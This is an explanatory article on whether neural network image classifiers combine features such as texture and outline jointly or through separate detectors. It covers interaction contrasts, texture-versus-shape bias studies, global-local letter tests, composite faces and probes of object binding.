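# Testing whether neural networks process feature conjunctions jointly or by separate detectors

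## What joint and separate processing of features mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it a label, such as "zebra" or "bicycle". Most current classifiers are artificial neural networks, which learn from labelled examples without being told which properties of a picture to use. When an object has two characteristic features, a classifier may therefore learn a separate detector for each and add or compare their results, or it may respond to the features jointly, so that the pair has an effect that the two features would not have separately. Psychologists were asking whether human sight and hearing process features jointly or separately long before image classifiers worked well, and much of the vocabulary and many of the experiments come from their work.

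A feature is any property of an input that a system can respond to, such as a colour, texture or outline. A conjunction is two or more features occurring together, usually in the same object. If a classifier has to pick out striped balls, the stripes are a local feature because a small patch of the image is enough to show them. The round outline is a global feature because a small patch of the rim shows only a slightly bent edge, and the classifier needs the arrangement of distant parts to tell a ball from a cushion. Texture and outline do not always divide this way. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021) sorts both textures and shapes into local and global kinds, and counts large textured backgrounds as global.

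### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. In the standard equations, set out in *How and what to learn* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a transfer function, usually a curve. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the labels.

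The curve matters for conjunctions because if every unit passed on its sum unchanged, the whole network would amount to one weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers it had. Feng and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart three images of a circle that differed only in brightness (1, 2 and 3). A network with curves learned all three, while one without curves learned the dimmest and the brightest but failed on the middle one, which requires an output that rises with brightness and then falls.

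The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each class. Each unit's score is called the logit of its class, and softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. When the only choice is "striped ball" or "not", the probability of a striped ball is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), so a logit of 0 means a probability of one half.

In a convolutional network, a unit in an early layer takes its input from a few neighbouring pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position. Units in later layers draw on larger regions of the image. The region that can affect a unit is called its receptive field, and it limits what the unit can detect. If the receptive field is much smaller than a striped ball in the image, the unit may respond to the stripes but can't detect the ball's whole outline. A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of patches and represents each patch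 by a list of numbers called a token. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that tokens can exchange information only through self-attention, which mixes each token with others using weights computed from the tokens themselves.

### Separate decisions, additive pooling and conjunctive processing

Let x stand for the evidence of stripes in an image and y for the evidence of a round outline. A classifier could use them in any of these ways:

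- Separate decisions: respond if x > θ₁ or y > θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are thresholds.
- Additive pooling: score = ax + by.
- Conjunctive processing: score = ax + by + cxy, with c different from zero.

One more unit of stripe evidence always raises the score by a under additive pooling, but under conjunctive processing the increase is a + cy, which depends on the outline.

Separate decisions and additive pooling both use separate detectors, but in separate decisions each detector applies its own threshold before the results are combined. If all thresholds are 1, a faded, half-hidden ball that gives x = 0.6 and y = 0.6 passes neither detector's threshold, so separate decisions produce no response. A pooled sum with equal weights is 1.2, which passes. If instead x = 1.2 and the outline counts against a ball, with y = −0.8, the stripe detector alone triggers a response under separate decisions,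 while the pooled sum is only 0.4 and produces none.

Perception researchers call the use of separate decisions probability summation. *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* credits Pirenne with the observation that two signals, each with its own chance of passing a threshold, are easier to detect than one. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* (Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli, 2013) gives the rule for a pattern with two parts. The chance of missing the whole is the product of the chances of missing each part, or 1 − p = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). By this rule, two detectors that each catch half of the signals together catch three quarters, only because each signal has a second chance of being caught.

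Pooling two parts in a single detector improves detection more than probability summation does. Dubois and colleagues measure the improvement by the energy an observer needs to detect a signal in noise. If a single detector sums two equally detectable parts, each part needs half the energy it would need alone. With probability summation, they estimate that each part needs about two thirds for human observers. Both figures assume independent noise in the two parts, and the second also depends on how steeply human detection improves with signal strength, so neither applies directly to a network. Most trained classifiers return the same scores every time for the same image, so any probabilities have to come from variation among images or from noise that the experimenter adds.

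Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built working image classifiers that add up evidence from separate patches. Their BagNets are convolutional networks whose units have receptive fields at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, in images of 224 by 224 pixels. The network computes a logit for every class from each patch and averages these over the image, regardless of where the patches lie. Brendel and Bethge remark that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. The additivity holds only between patches, so a BagNet can still process a stripe and a bit of curved rim jointly if both fall within the same patch.

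### The interaction contrast

To find out whether two features combine additively, an experimenter needs the classifier's score in four cases: neither feature, stripes only, round outline only, and both. A plain box, a striped box, a plain ball and a striped ball would do. Let x and y be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let m be the score with neither. The conjunctive formula then gives

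- neither: m
- stripes only: m + a
- round outline only: m + b
- both: m + a + b + c

The interaction contrast is the score with both features, minus the two scores with one feature each, plus the score with neither. Everything cancels except c. The contrast equals the coefficient of the product term in a regression, which Rohrer and Arslan (2021) describe as the usual measure of an interaction in psychology.

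| Image | Separate decisions (response) | Additive pooling (logit) | Conjunctive processing (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped box | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Plain ball | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Striped ball | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction contrast | −1 | 0 | 2.7 |

Suppose the logit is 0 with neither feature, 2 with stripes alone, 1 with roundness alone and 3 with both. The contrast is then 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0, because each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. If the logits are instead 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 3, the contrast is 3 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 2.7, so almost all of the response to the striped ball depends on the two features occurring together. Separate decisions give a negative contrast, because a second feature adds nothing once the first has triggered the response. However, a negative contrast does not prove separate decisions, since it also appears when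 one feature suppresses the effect of the other.

The formula has four free numbers, m, a, b and c, so it can fit any four scores. The contrast describes how the output behaves, and networks that work quite differently inside can have the same contrast. With more than two features, there are also interactions among three or more, which need contrasts with more terms.

### Why the scale matters

Suppose the four logits are −4, −2, −2 and 0. They are additive, with each feature adding 2. The probabilities are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, and their contrast is 0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018, or about 0.28. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would conclude that stripes and roundness reinforce each other. Additive logits of 0, 5, 5 and 10 give the opposite impression. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.993, 0.993 and almost 1, and the contrast is about −0.49, because either feature alone already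 raises the probability nearly to 1.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for memory experiments. He imagined a study in which the proportion of correct answers falls faster over time in one condition than in a second, and drew four possible curves relating the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. Under two of the curves, the information also faded faster in the first condition. Under another it faded equally fast in both, and under the last it faded more slowly in the first. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow his example of a 100-kilometre drive, where the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h but about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70.

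The sign of an interaction can flip between logits and probabilities in a single dataset. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a company whose mentoring programme cut the chance of quitting from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among on-site staff. The reduction was larger for on-site staff in percentage points but larger for remote staff in logits.

Loftus showed that only crossovers survive every rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. In a crossover, the direction of one feature's effect depends on the other feature, as when stripes raise the score of a ball and lower the score of a box. The contrast of 2.7 in the table is not a crossover, so rescaling can remove it. If 0.1 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 2, while 0 and 3 stay the same, the conjunctive column turns into the additive one.

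How much this matters for neural networks is debatable. A psychologist has to infer the hidden quantity behind a response, whereas a network's logits can be read directly. Logits also have a natural interpretation, because independent pieces of evidence for a yes-or-no question add up on the logit scale. This is a good reason to compute contrasts on logits, but a weaker reason to treat every nonzero contrast as proof of a conjunctive mechanism. In a classifier with many classes, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it is safer to use the difference between two classes' logits than a single raw logit.

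### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

If the test images are all striped balls and plain boxes, the three classifiers in the table can all score 100 per cent, because each gives its highest output to the striped ball and its lowest to the plain box. They differ on striped boxes and plain balls, which may hardly ever appear in ordinary photographs because the features of real objects tend to occur together.

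Even with those extra images, yes-or-no answers may not distinguish the possibilities, although graded scores do. With a cut-off of 2.5, the additive classifier accepts only the striped ball, just as the conjunctive classifier does with the same cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the additive classifier accepts everything except the plain box, as separate decisions do.

Brendel and Bethge's BagNets also show that a network can classify photographs of whole objects with high accuracy without processing how distant parts fit together. They were tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where a common measure of success is how often the right label is among a classifier's five highest-scoring ones. By this measure, the BagNet with 17-pixel patches reached 80.5 per cent, about as good as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning prominent in 2012. The version with 33-pixel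 patches reached 87.6 per cent.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether conventional networks behave additively. They masked patches of an image one at a time, added up the changes in the logit, and compared the total with the change from masking all the patches at once. They found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart in VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, and more in deeper and more accurate networks. They measured agreement by correlating the two quantities across images. This is rather lenient, because the correlation would be perfect even if masking all the patches at once always changed the logit by half the summed amount.

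### Output, internal code and binding

An interaction contrast concerns the network's output. The term "joint processing" is often used for two other questions as well: whether something inside the network represents the combination of features, and whether the network's activity carries information about which object has which feature. The second is the question of binding, which arises when several objects are present.

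If x and y register stripes and roundness anywhere in an image, both equal 1 for an image of a striped box next to a plain ball. The conjunctive classifier in the table then gives a logit of 3, the same as for a striped ball. Its output depends strongly on the combination of features, but it does not bind those features to objects.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) separates two abilities along these lines. A model has concept recognition if it scores every colour and shape in the scene above every absent one, and object recognition if it scores every object in the scene above every absent combination. Binding requires both. A purely additive code, which gives each colour and shape its own vector and represents a scene by their sum, cannot achieve binding because different scenes can have the same sum. For example, a red square with a blue circle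 and a blue square with a red circle both give red + square + blue + circle. Multiplying the colour and shape vectors within each object before adding, which computes the cxy term for each object, can keep the scenes distinct.

An output can also depend on a combination of features without the network having a dedicated internal code for that combination. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) distinguishes a compositional code, which reuses the same components for a feature wherever it occurs, from a conjunctive code, which gives each combination its own pattern. In Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text, the similarities between object representations correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from a conjunctive one. The two expected patterns overlap because every combination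 is most similar to itself in both, so the 0.63 correlation is weak evidence for a conjunctive code. A later layer can still make the output depend on the pair by multiplying the components of a compositional code.

CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors and scores how well they match, shows the opposite gap, in which information is present inside the model but has little effect on the output. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP computer-generated scenes of two objects, each with the right caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP scored the right caption higher 56 per cent of the time on one set of scenes and 50 per cent on another. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both. Yet a probe, a small model trained to read a property from another network's internal activity, recovered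 the colour of a named object from the image vector with 96 per cent accuracy on the first set. A probe on encoders trained to register only which attributes were present reached 66 per cent, and the gap between 66 and 96 is better evidence of binding than the gap between 96 and the 12 per cent expected from guessing among eight colours.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding information as what a network's representation carries about the objects in a scene beyond what it carries about their features. They write this as I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z), where O is the objects, Z the representation, F the list of features, and I measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They tested DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, on scenes of 18 coloured shapes. From the single token that summarises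 the image, a linear probe recovered 0.8 per cent of the binding information, and a probe that could multiply pairs of activations recovered 37.9 per cent. From the full set of patch tokens, a probe with its own attention step recovered 94.1 per cent. They caution that the network may never use the information a probe can decode.

Some studies of binding examine patches instead of features. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether two patches belong to the same object and reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on DINOv2, where always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that accuracy depends heavily on the distance between the patches. For pairs of patches from one object, it fell from 97.5 per cent on the smallest objects to 61.6 per cent on the largest, mainly because large objects contain patches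 that are far apart. The probes also confused two objects of the same class more often than two of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points. A striped ball among plain balls is an example of objects of the same class.

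## Removing, scrambling or opposing local and global features

In ordinary photographs, an object's texture (a local feature) and its outline (a global feature) nearly always indicate the same label. To find out which one a classifier uses, researchers train it on images in which both features predict the label, then test it on images that separate the two. For example, if the training images show striped balls and dotted boxes, the test set contains new striped balls and dotted boxes, patches of stripes or dots without an outline, plain balls and boxes, and conflicting images such as striped boxes.

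The interpretation of these results depends on the training set. Here, either feature alone is enough for a perfect score, so the network can learn the texture, the outline or both, and the tests show which it learned. The training does not require the network to process the two features jointly.

To require joint processing, an experimenter has to make each feature useless on its own. One way is to put striped balls and dotted boxes in class A, and dotted balls and striped boxes in class B. Under additive pooling, let m be the score of a dotted box, a the change in score from dots to stripes, and b the change from a box's outline to a ball's. The two kinds of image in class A then score m + a + b and m, and those in class B score m + a and m + b. Both pairs have the same total, so no cut-off can separate the A scores from the B scores. With equal numbers of each kind of image, additive pooling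 and separate decisions get at most 75 per cent right, so higher accuracy is evidence of conjunctive processing.

Even then, success shows only that the network can process the features jointly when the labels require it. The same network might use stripes alone after training on photographs. The task also no longer tests joint processing if only striped balls belong to class A and the other three kinds belong to class B, because a network can solve it by adding the outputs of separate detectors and applying a high cut-off.

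### Which of two cues a learner picks up

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained small networks to sort artificial images of 30 by 30 pixels into three classes. Either of two cues was enough to identify the class. One was the arrangement of 27 scattered pixels, which were spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in the corners. The other was the number of plus signs (one, two or three) among three small symbols at random positions, where the rest were crosses.

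After training on both cues, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units correctly classified 97.46 per cent of new images with both cues present, 96.17 per cent with only the pattern, and 33.26 per cent with only the symbols, which is no better than guessing among three classes. The same kind of network reached 100 per cent when trained only on the symbols, but this took about 849 passes through the training data, against 95 for the pattern alone. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles on whichever cue reduces the errors sooner.

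A network may fail a single-cue test only because removing a cue produces a kind of image it has never seen. Adding a cue can also cause this problem. The accuracy of the network trained only on symbols fell from 100 to 68 per cent when the pattern was added, although the symbols were still there. A conflict test avoids much of this problem because both cues stay in the image. When the pattern belonged to the wrong class in 23 per cent of the test images, the network trained on both cues got 75.6 per cent right, close to the 77 per cent of images with a correct pattern, so it was ignoring the symbols.

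Wolnitza and Dellen then used images with 23 per cent wrong patterns for training as well. The network now learned both cues, with 85 per cent correct on symbols alone, 77 per cent on the pattern alone and 96 per cent on both together. Networks with ten hidden layers mostly failed to learn both, and one with 100 units per layer stayed at 33 per cent on the symbols. These are tiny networks from 2019, but they show how much the choice of cue can depend on the training set and on how easily a particular network learns each cue.

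Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, gave all four tests to people and to ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The learners had to sort figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments, and the arrangement of the segments, its shape, predicted the category. So did a second feature, which was the place and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure, depending on the experiment. Malhotra and colleagues scored conflicting images by the category of the shape, which gives each strategy its own pattern of results:

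| Learner relies on | Both features | Conflict | Shape only | Second feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
| Either feature | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither feature | low | low | low | low |

The table does not include a learner that needs both features together. Such a learner would perform well when both features are present and badly when only one is. In a yes-or-no task, however, a learner that sums separate evidence for each feature and applies a high cut-off could produce the same pattern.

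When shape and a second feature both predicted the category perfectly, people used shape in three of the four experiments. They scored between 20 and 24 per cent on the patch, segment and size features, where guessing gives 20. ResNet-50 relied more on the second feature in all four experiments, although it also learned some shape in three. Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from a fifth of the training images, so that the second feature was the better predictor. The network now relied almost entirely on the second feature, while people still used shape in the same three experiments.

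In the fourth experiment, which used the colour of the whole figure, 12 of the 25 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. Yet the group's average scores were high with both features and intermediate on the other three tests, as if each person had learned a bit of both. An average over several trained networks could mislead in the same way.

Competition with shape was not the only cause of people's failures. When no shape was present, they learned the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly (98.67 per cent) and patch size partly (52.40 per cent), but stayed at chance on the single segment and the single patch. Another group did no better on those two, despite being told which feature to look for and having three seconds per image instead of one and a larger bonus. The network learned all four features. One kind of learner may therefore rely mainly on a visible, perfectly predictive cue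 that another does not use.

### Texture against shape in natural images

Many researchers have tested networks that were already trained on photographs. The best-known example is Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tested single-cue images and found that networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. They point out that the networks might have done badly because drawings look so unlike the training photographs.

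They therefore made 1,280 conflicting images with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another. A typical image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, and the networks classified the same images. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores may not apply to current networks.

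Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the bias comes largely from the training images. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose to 81 per cent. BagNets, which use only small image patches, were much less accurate on the repainted images, which suggests that small patches alone are not enough for this task. ResNet-50 reached a top-five accuracy of 79 per cent on these images, compared with 48.9 per cent for the BagNet with 33-pixel patches and 10 per cent for the one with 9-pixel patches. The 9-pixel version reached 70 per cent on ordinary ImageNet images.

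However, Malhotra and colleagues found that a shape bias acquired in this way disappears when a new task favours another cue. They took a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images and taught it their five categories. When the second feature predicted the category better than shape did, the network relied on the second feature, even when they froze every layer but the last. The people in their study had a lifetime of experience with shapes, which may explain some of the difference between them and the network.

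Researchers have since disagreed about how strong the texture bias was. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly. Traces of shape remain in the textures, and one cue often obscures the other, as when elephant skin makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. People's agreement about the original images was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement.

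Shape bias is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. A rise in shape bias may only mean that the network has become worse at textures. The usual scoring also considers only a few preselected classes, although the network's first choice may be something else. When Kim and colleagues counted first choices among all of ImageNet's classes, convolutional networks recognised on average only 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures, compared with 20 and 30 per cent with the restricted classes. On a new set of cleaner images, from classes chosen for their distinctive shapes or textures, they recognised 46 and 63 per cent. The shape biases calculated from these averages are 16, 40 and 42 per cent respectively. The networks recognise textures better than shapes on all three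 measures, but the size of the bias depends heavily on the images and the scoring.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as short stretches of contour, and that newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers rely on it much less. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

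*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports the newest conflict test, which used a modified version of TinyImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs. Standard vision encoders still mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. All three recent studies tested image classifiers or vision encoders, so their results do not directly apply to large vision-language models that answer in text.

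### Local contour and global shape

If networks rely on local shape, they can prefer shape over texture without preferring global over local features. Psychologists had already separated global from local features without using texture. In *Forest Before Trees*, Navon (1977) built large letters out of small ones, such as a large H made of small S's. He used the same two letters at both levels, so neither level was more complex or familiar, and the large letter did not predict the small ones.

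In one experiment, 14 students saw such a figure for 40 milliseconds at an unpredictable location and reported either the large letter or the small ones, as instructed. The level they were not reporting could show the same letter, the opposite letter or a neutral shape.

| Letter to report | Neutral | Same letter | Opposite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 462 ms | 471 ms | 477 ms |
| Small | 573 ms | 581 ms | 664 ms |

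People reported the large letter more than 100 milliseconds faster than the small ones, an effect called the global advantage. A conflicting large letter delayed reports of the small letters by 83 milliseconds compared with a matching one, and every student showed this delay. Conflicting small letters delayed reports of the large letter by only 6 milliseconds, too little to be reliable. In another experiment, people listened to spoken letters while such figures appeared on a screen, and all but three failed to notice that the figures were made of letters.

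Navon concluded that vision works from the whole towards the details, but later studies qualified this. According to *Does attentional selectivity in global/local processing improve discretely or gradually?*, which level takes precedence depends on the relative size of the letters, how densely they are packed, where they fall on the retina and the viewer's expertise. Interference also does not show that people process the two letters as a combination, because two separate detectors competing for the same key press would cause a delay too. In addition, a matching large letter gave no benefit over a neutral shape.

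Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou (2023), in *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a version of the test on networks trained on photographs. They trained the networks further on 3,000 simple circles and squares, then showed them 4,152 large circles and squares made of small ones. ResNet-18's answer matched the small shapes in 85.24 per cent of the images and the large shape in 53.65 per cent. The figures for InceptionV3 were 75.6 and 62.15 per cent.

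The two percentages add up to more than 100 because some images, such as circles made of circles, have the same shape at both levels. If these made up half the set, ResNet-18 classified about 82 per cent of the conflicting images by their small shapes, and InceptionV3 about 63 per cent. Both networks thus showed a local preference, the reverse of what Navon found in people. The comparison is loose, though, because Navon told people which level to report, while the networks had only learned to name simple shapes and were not told which level to use.

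Rezvani and colleagues also built a small network that blurs the image before analysing it. This network matched the large shape in 86.28 per cent of the images and the small ones in 56.42 per cent. Blurring merges the small squares that form a large circle into a thick curved line, and a curve detector can then respond to any part of it. A network can therefore give the "global" answer without comparing distant parts of the figure.

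Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, reached a similar explanation by retraining networks. They retrained AlexNet on 16,000 images of outline circles and squares until it misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of new ones. Then they showed it eight figures with conflicting local and global shapes, either circles made of small corners or squares made of small arcs. AlexNet classified only two of the eight by their overall shape, both of them circles with very small corners. VGG-19, a deeper network, gave the same answers. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ImageNet images called almost everything a circle, so its shape bias in the texture test did not enable it to classify these figures by overall shape.

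Next, they retrained AlexNet on circles and squares made of straight pieces, squiggles, clouds or stars, so the small elements no longer predicted the label. AlexNet then classified six of the eight conflicting figures by their overall shape, while VGG-19 improved only to four. Retraining only AlexNet's last layer worked about as well as retraining the whole network, so the useful features must already have been present, and the new training mainly gave them more weight.

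Further tests suggested that these features detected coarser contours rather than whole circles. Breaking four of the figures into disconnected fragments changed none of AlexNet's answers and did not reliably change its confidence. AlexNet went back to calling a circle a square, with 84.6 per cent confidence, when the circle was made of fewer, larger corners. When the elements were straight lines at random angles, AlexNet called nearly everything a circle and got 59.3 per cent right. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have no access to global shape, which is a strong claim to base on two shapes, a handful of test figures and networks from 2012 to 2015. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that larger local detectors can change a network's answers from local to global.

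### Global tasks with local solutions

A BagNet is a more direct test of how much a task depends on relations between distant parts of the image, because it scores each patch separately and combines the scores only by averaging them. The network converts each patch into 2,048 numbers, from which a linear classifier computes a score for every class. The patch scores for each class form a map of the evidence for that class across the image.

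Brendel and Bethge used these scores to identify the patches their BagNets relied on in ImageNet. The networks recognised the tench, a fish, partly by the fingers of the anglers holding it, and book jackets by their lettering. Across images, the logits of the BagNet with 33-pixel patches correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, so ordinary networks may have learned similar cues, although two networks can produce similar logits for different reasons.

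Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, used a BagNet to examine a task that seems to need global processing. Each image contained a figure made of three to nine straight lines, surrounded by short lines as distractors, and the task was to say whether the figure was closed or had a gap. People are thought to solve such tasks by following the contour. When shown two images for a tenth of a second each, participants chose the closed figure 88.39 per cent of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on the task reached 99.95 per cent.

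A BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches still reached close to 90 per cent accuracy. Its evidence maps pointed to a flaw in the images. All the distractor lines were at least 32 pixels long, so a short line with a loose end almost always belonged to an open figure. The network could detect the gap from a single patch, without following the contour.

Further tests suggest that ResNet-50 did not solve the task the same way as the BagNet. When the distractors also had short lines, the BagNet failed and ResNet-50 still did well. But ResNet-50 does not seem to have learned what a closed figure is. Its accuracy dropped almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, even though Funke and colleagues had adjusted its cut-off for each new set of images. The BagNet result proves that most of the task can be solved with local features, but not how another network solves it or how ResNet-50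 got the last ten per cent right.

### From reliance to combination

Most of these experiments measure which feature a network relies on, but two networks can rely on the same feature and combine features differently. The numbers below describe two imaginary versions of the classifier trained on striped balls and dotted boxes, where a positive score means "striped ball" and a negative score means "dotted box". The first adds the evidence from texture and outline. In the second, each feature alone has the same effect as in the first, but the total grows by half when the two features agree and shrinks by half when they conflict.

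| Test image | Additive score | Conjunctive score |
|---|---|---|
| Striped ball | 4 | 6 |
| Stripes without an outline | 3 | 3 |
| Plain ball | 1 | 1 |
| Striped box | 2 | 1 |
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |

Both classifiers answer "striped ball" to the first four images, have the same accuracy on every test, and always classify by texture when the features conflict. Computing the interaction contrast requires the graded scores. It is 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the first classifier and 6 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 for the second.

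Brendel and Bethge's masking test is the one experiment described here that measures combination in this sense. They divided each image into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, which covered about a quarter of the image. If ℓ(x) is the logit for the whole image and δᵢ is the change that masks patch i, a network that adds up its patches obeys

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

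The left side is the loss from masking all the patches together, and the right side is the sum of the losses from masking each one alone. With only two patches, the right side minus the left is the interaction contrast. But the test separates places rather than features, since masking part of a striped ball's rim removes both stripes and outline. The weak interactions measured between distant patches in VGG-16 therefore do not show how that network combines texture with outline.

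A feature can affect a classifier's output even when accuracy on that feature alone is at chance. A third classifier might score a plain ball 0, stripes alone 3 and a striped ball 6. The ball's outline doubles the effect of the stripes, but a single-cue test would make it look as if the classifier had never learned the outline, because it would have to guess on plain balls.

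## Keeping the parts and changing their arrangement

Removing a feature, or setting two features against each other, changes what an image contains. Researchers can also keep an object's parts and change only their configuration, or spatial arrangement. For example, they can cut a picture of a striped ball into four quarters and swap the quarters diagonally. The stripes and the four arcs of the rim remain, but the arcs now bulge towards the middle and enclose a four-pointed star.

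If a classifier scores each piece separately and adds the results, its score is f(p₁) + f(p₂) + f(p₃) + f(p₄). Rearranging the pieces only reorders the terms, so the ball and the star get the same score. If separate detectors each apply a threshold instead, they make the same decisions for both pictures, so the answer is also the same. A classifier that tells the two pictures apart must therefore use some information about where the pieces are.

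A classifier whose output changes when the parts are rearranged may still be additive. A detector can be tied to a place, for instance by counting an upward-bulging arc as evidence only in the top half of the image. The sum of such detectors changes when the parts move, although no part alters the effect of any other. If a classifier gives the same answer for every arrangement, however, it is not relying on the configuration of those parts.

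### The composite face test

In 1987 Young, Hellawell and Hay joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the person in the top half. People answered more slowly when the two halves lined up to form what looked like a new face than when they were misaligned. A detector for the top half alone should have been equally fast in both cases.

Akbari and Dobs (2025), in *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, used a matching task with 29 people. Each person saw a composite for 200 milliseconds, visual noise for 500 and another composite for 200, then judged whether the two top halves were the same. On congruent trials, the bottom halves called for the same answer as the top halves, because both pairs matched or both differed. On incongruent trials, they called for the opposite answer.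 If D is how well people told matching top halves from different ones, the composite effect is

(D congruent − D incongruent) for aligned halves − (D congruent − D incongruent) for misaligned halves

This has the form of an interaction contrast, with congruence and alignment in place of the two features. The misaligned pictures are a control. If people have trouble with the bottom half only because two answers compete for the same key press, they should have about as much trouble when the halves are misaligned.

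Greater interference between aligned halves suggests that people process them jointly, but misalignment may also make the bottom half easier to ignore. Curby (2026), in *Breakdown of holistic face processing with vertical displacement*, argues that moving the halves apart weakens the composite effect because people no longer group them, not because the stretched face looks biologically impossible. If so, two separate detectors could produce the effect, provided that grouping lets more evidence from the bottom half affect the decision.

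Grouping may also explain which other objects show the effect. Akbari and Dobs found effects of similar size for faces and for unfamiliar line patterns with strong grouping cues. By contrast, *Mechanisms of the composite face effect (CFE)* (2026) reports no significant effect for checkerboards, even after people became familiar with them.

Akbari and Dobs then showed the faces and line patterns to three copies of VGG-16. They had trained one to recognise 423 kinds of object and another to recognise 1,714 people by their faces, and had left the third untrained. Nobody can instruct such a network to judge only the top half, so they measured how similar each layer's internal responses to two composites were, and how much this similarity dropped when the halves were aligned. If the network combines the halves, aligned composites should produce less similar responses than misaligned ones.

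Faces produced the effect only in the face-trained network, and turning them upside down disrupted it, as it does in people. Line patterns produced an effect in both trained networks, whatever the patterns' orientation. The untrained network showed no effect. All three networks received the same images, so the face effect must depend on what the network had learned.

The evidence from line patterns is weaker. The line-pattern effect emerged in earlier layers than the face effect, which peaked late. Units in early layers cover only small areas, so they may have responded to lines that met at the join when the halves were aligned. The network measure also differs from the human one because it involves no judgement and no attempt to ignore anything.

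### Rearranged silhouettes

A composite face test measures whether one half of a face affects the response to the other. Rearranged silhouettes test more directly whether a classifier needs the arrangement of an object's parts to name it. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, cut animal silhouettes across the middle and changed them in two ways, which Jarvers and Neumann (2023) describe in detail in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*. In "fragmented" silhouettes, the halves were separated, while in "Frankenstein" silhouettes, they still met but faced opposite directions.

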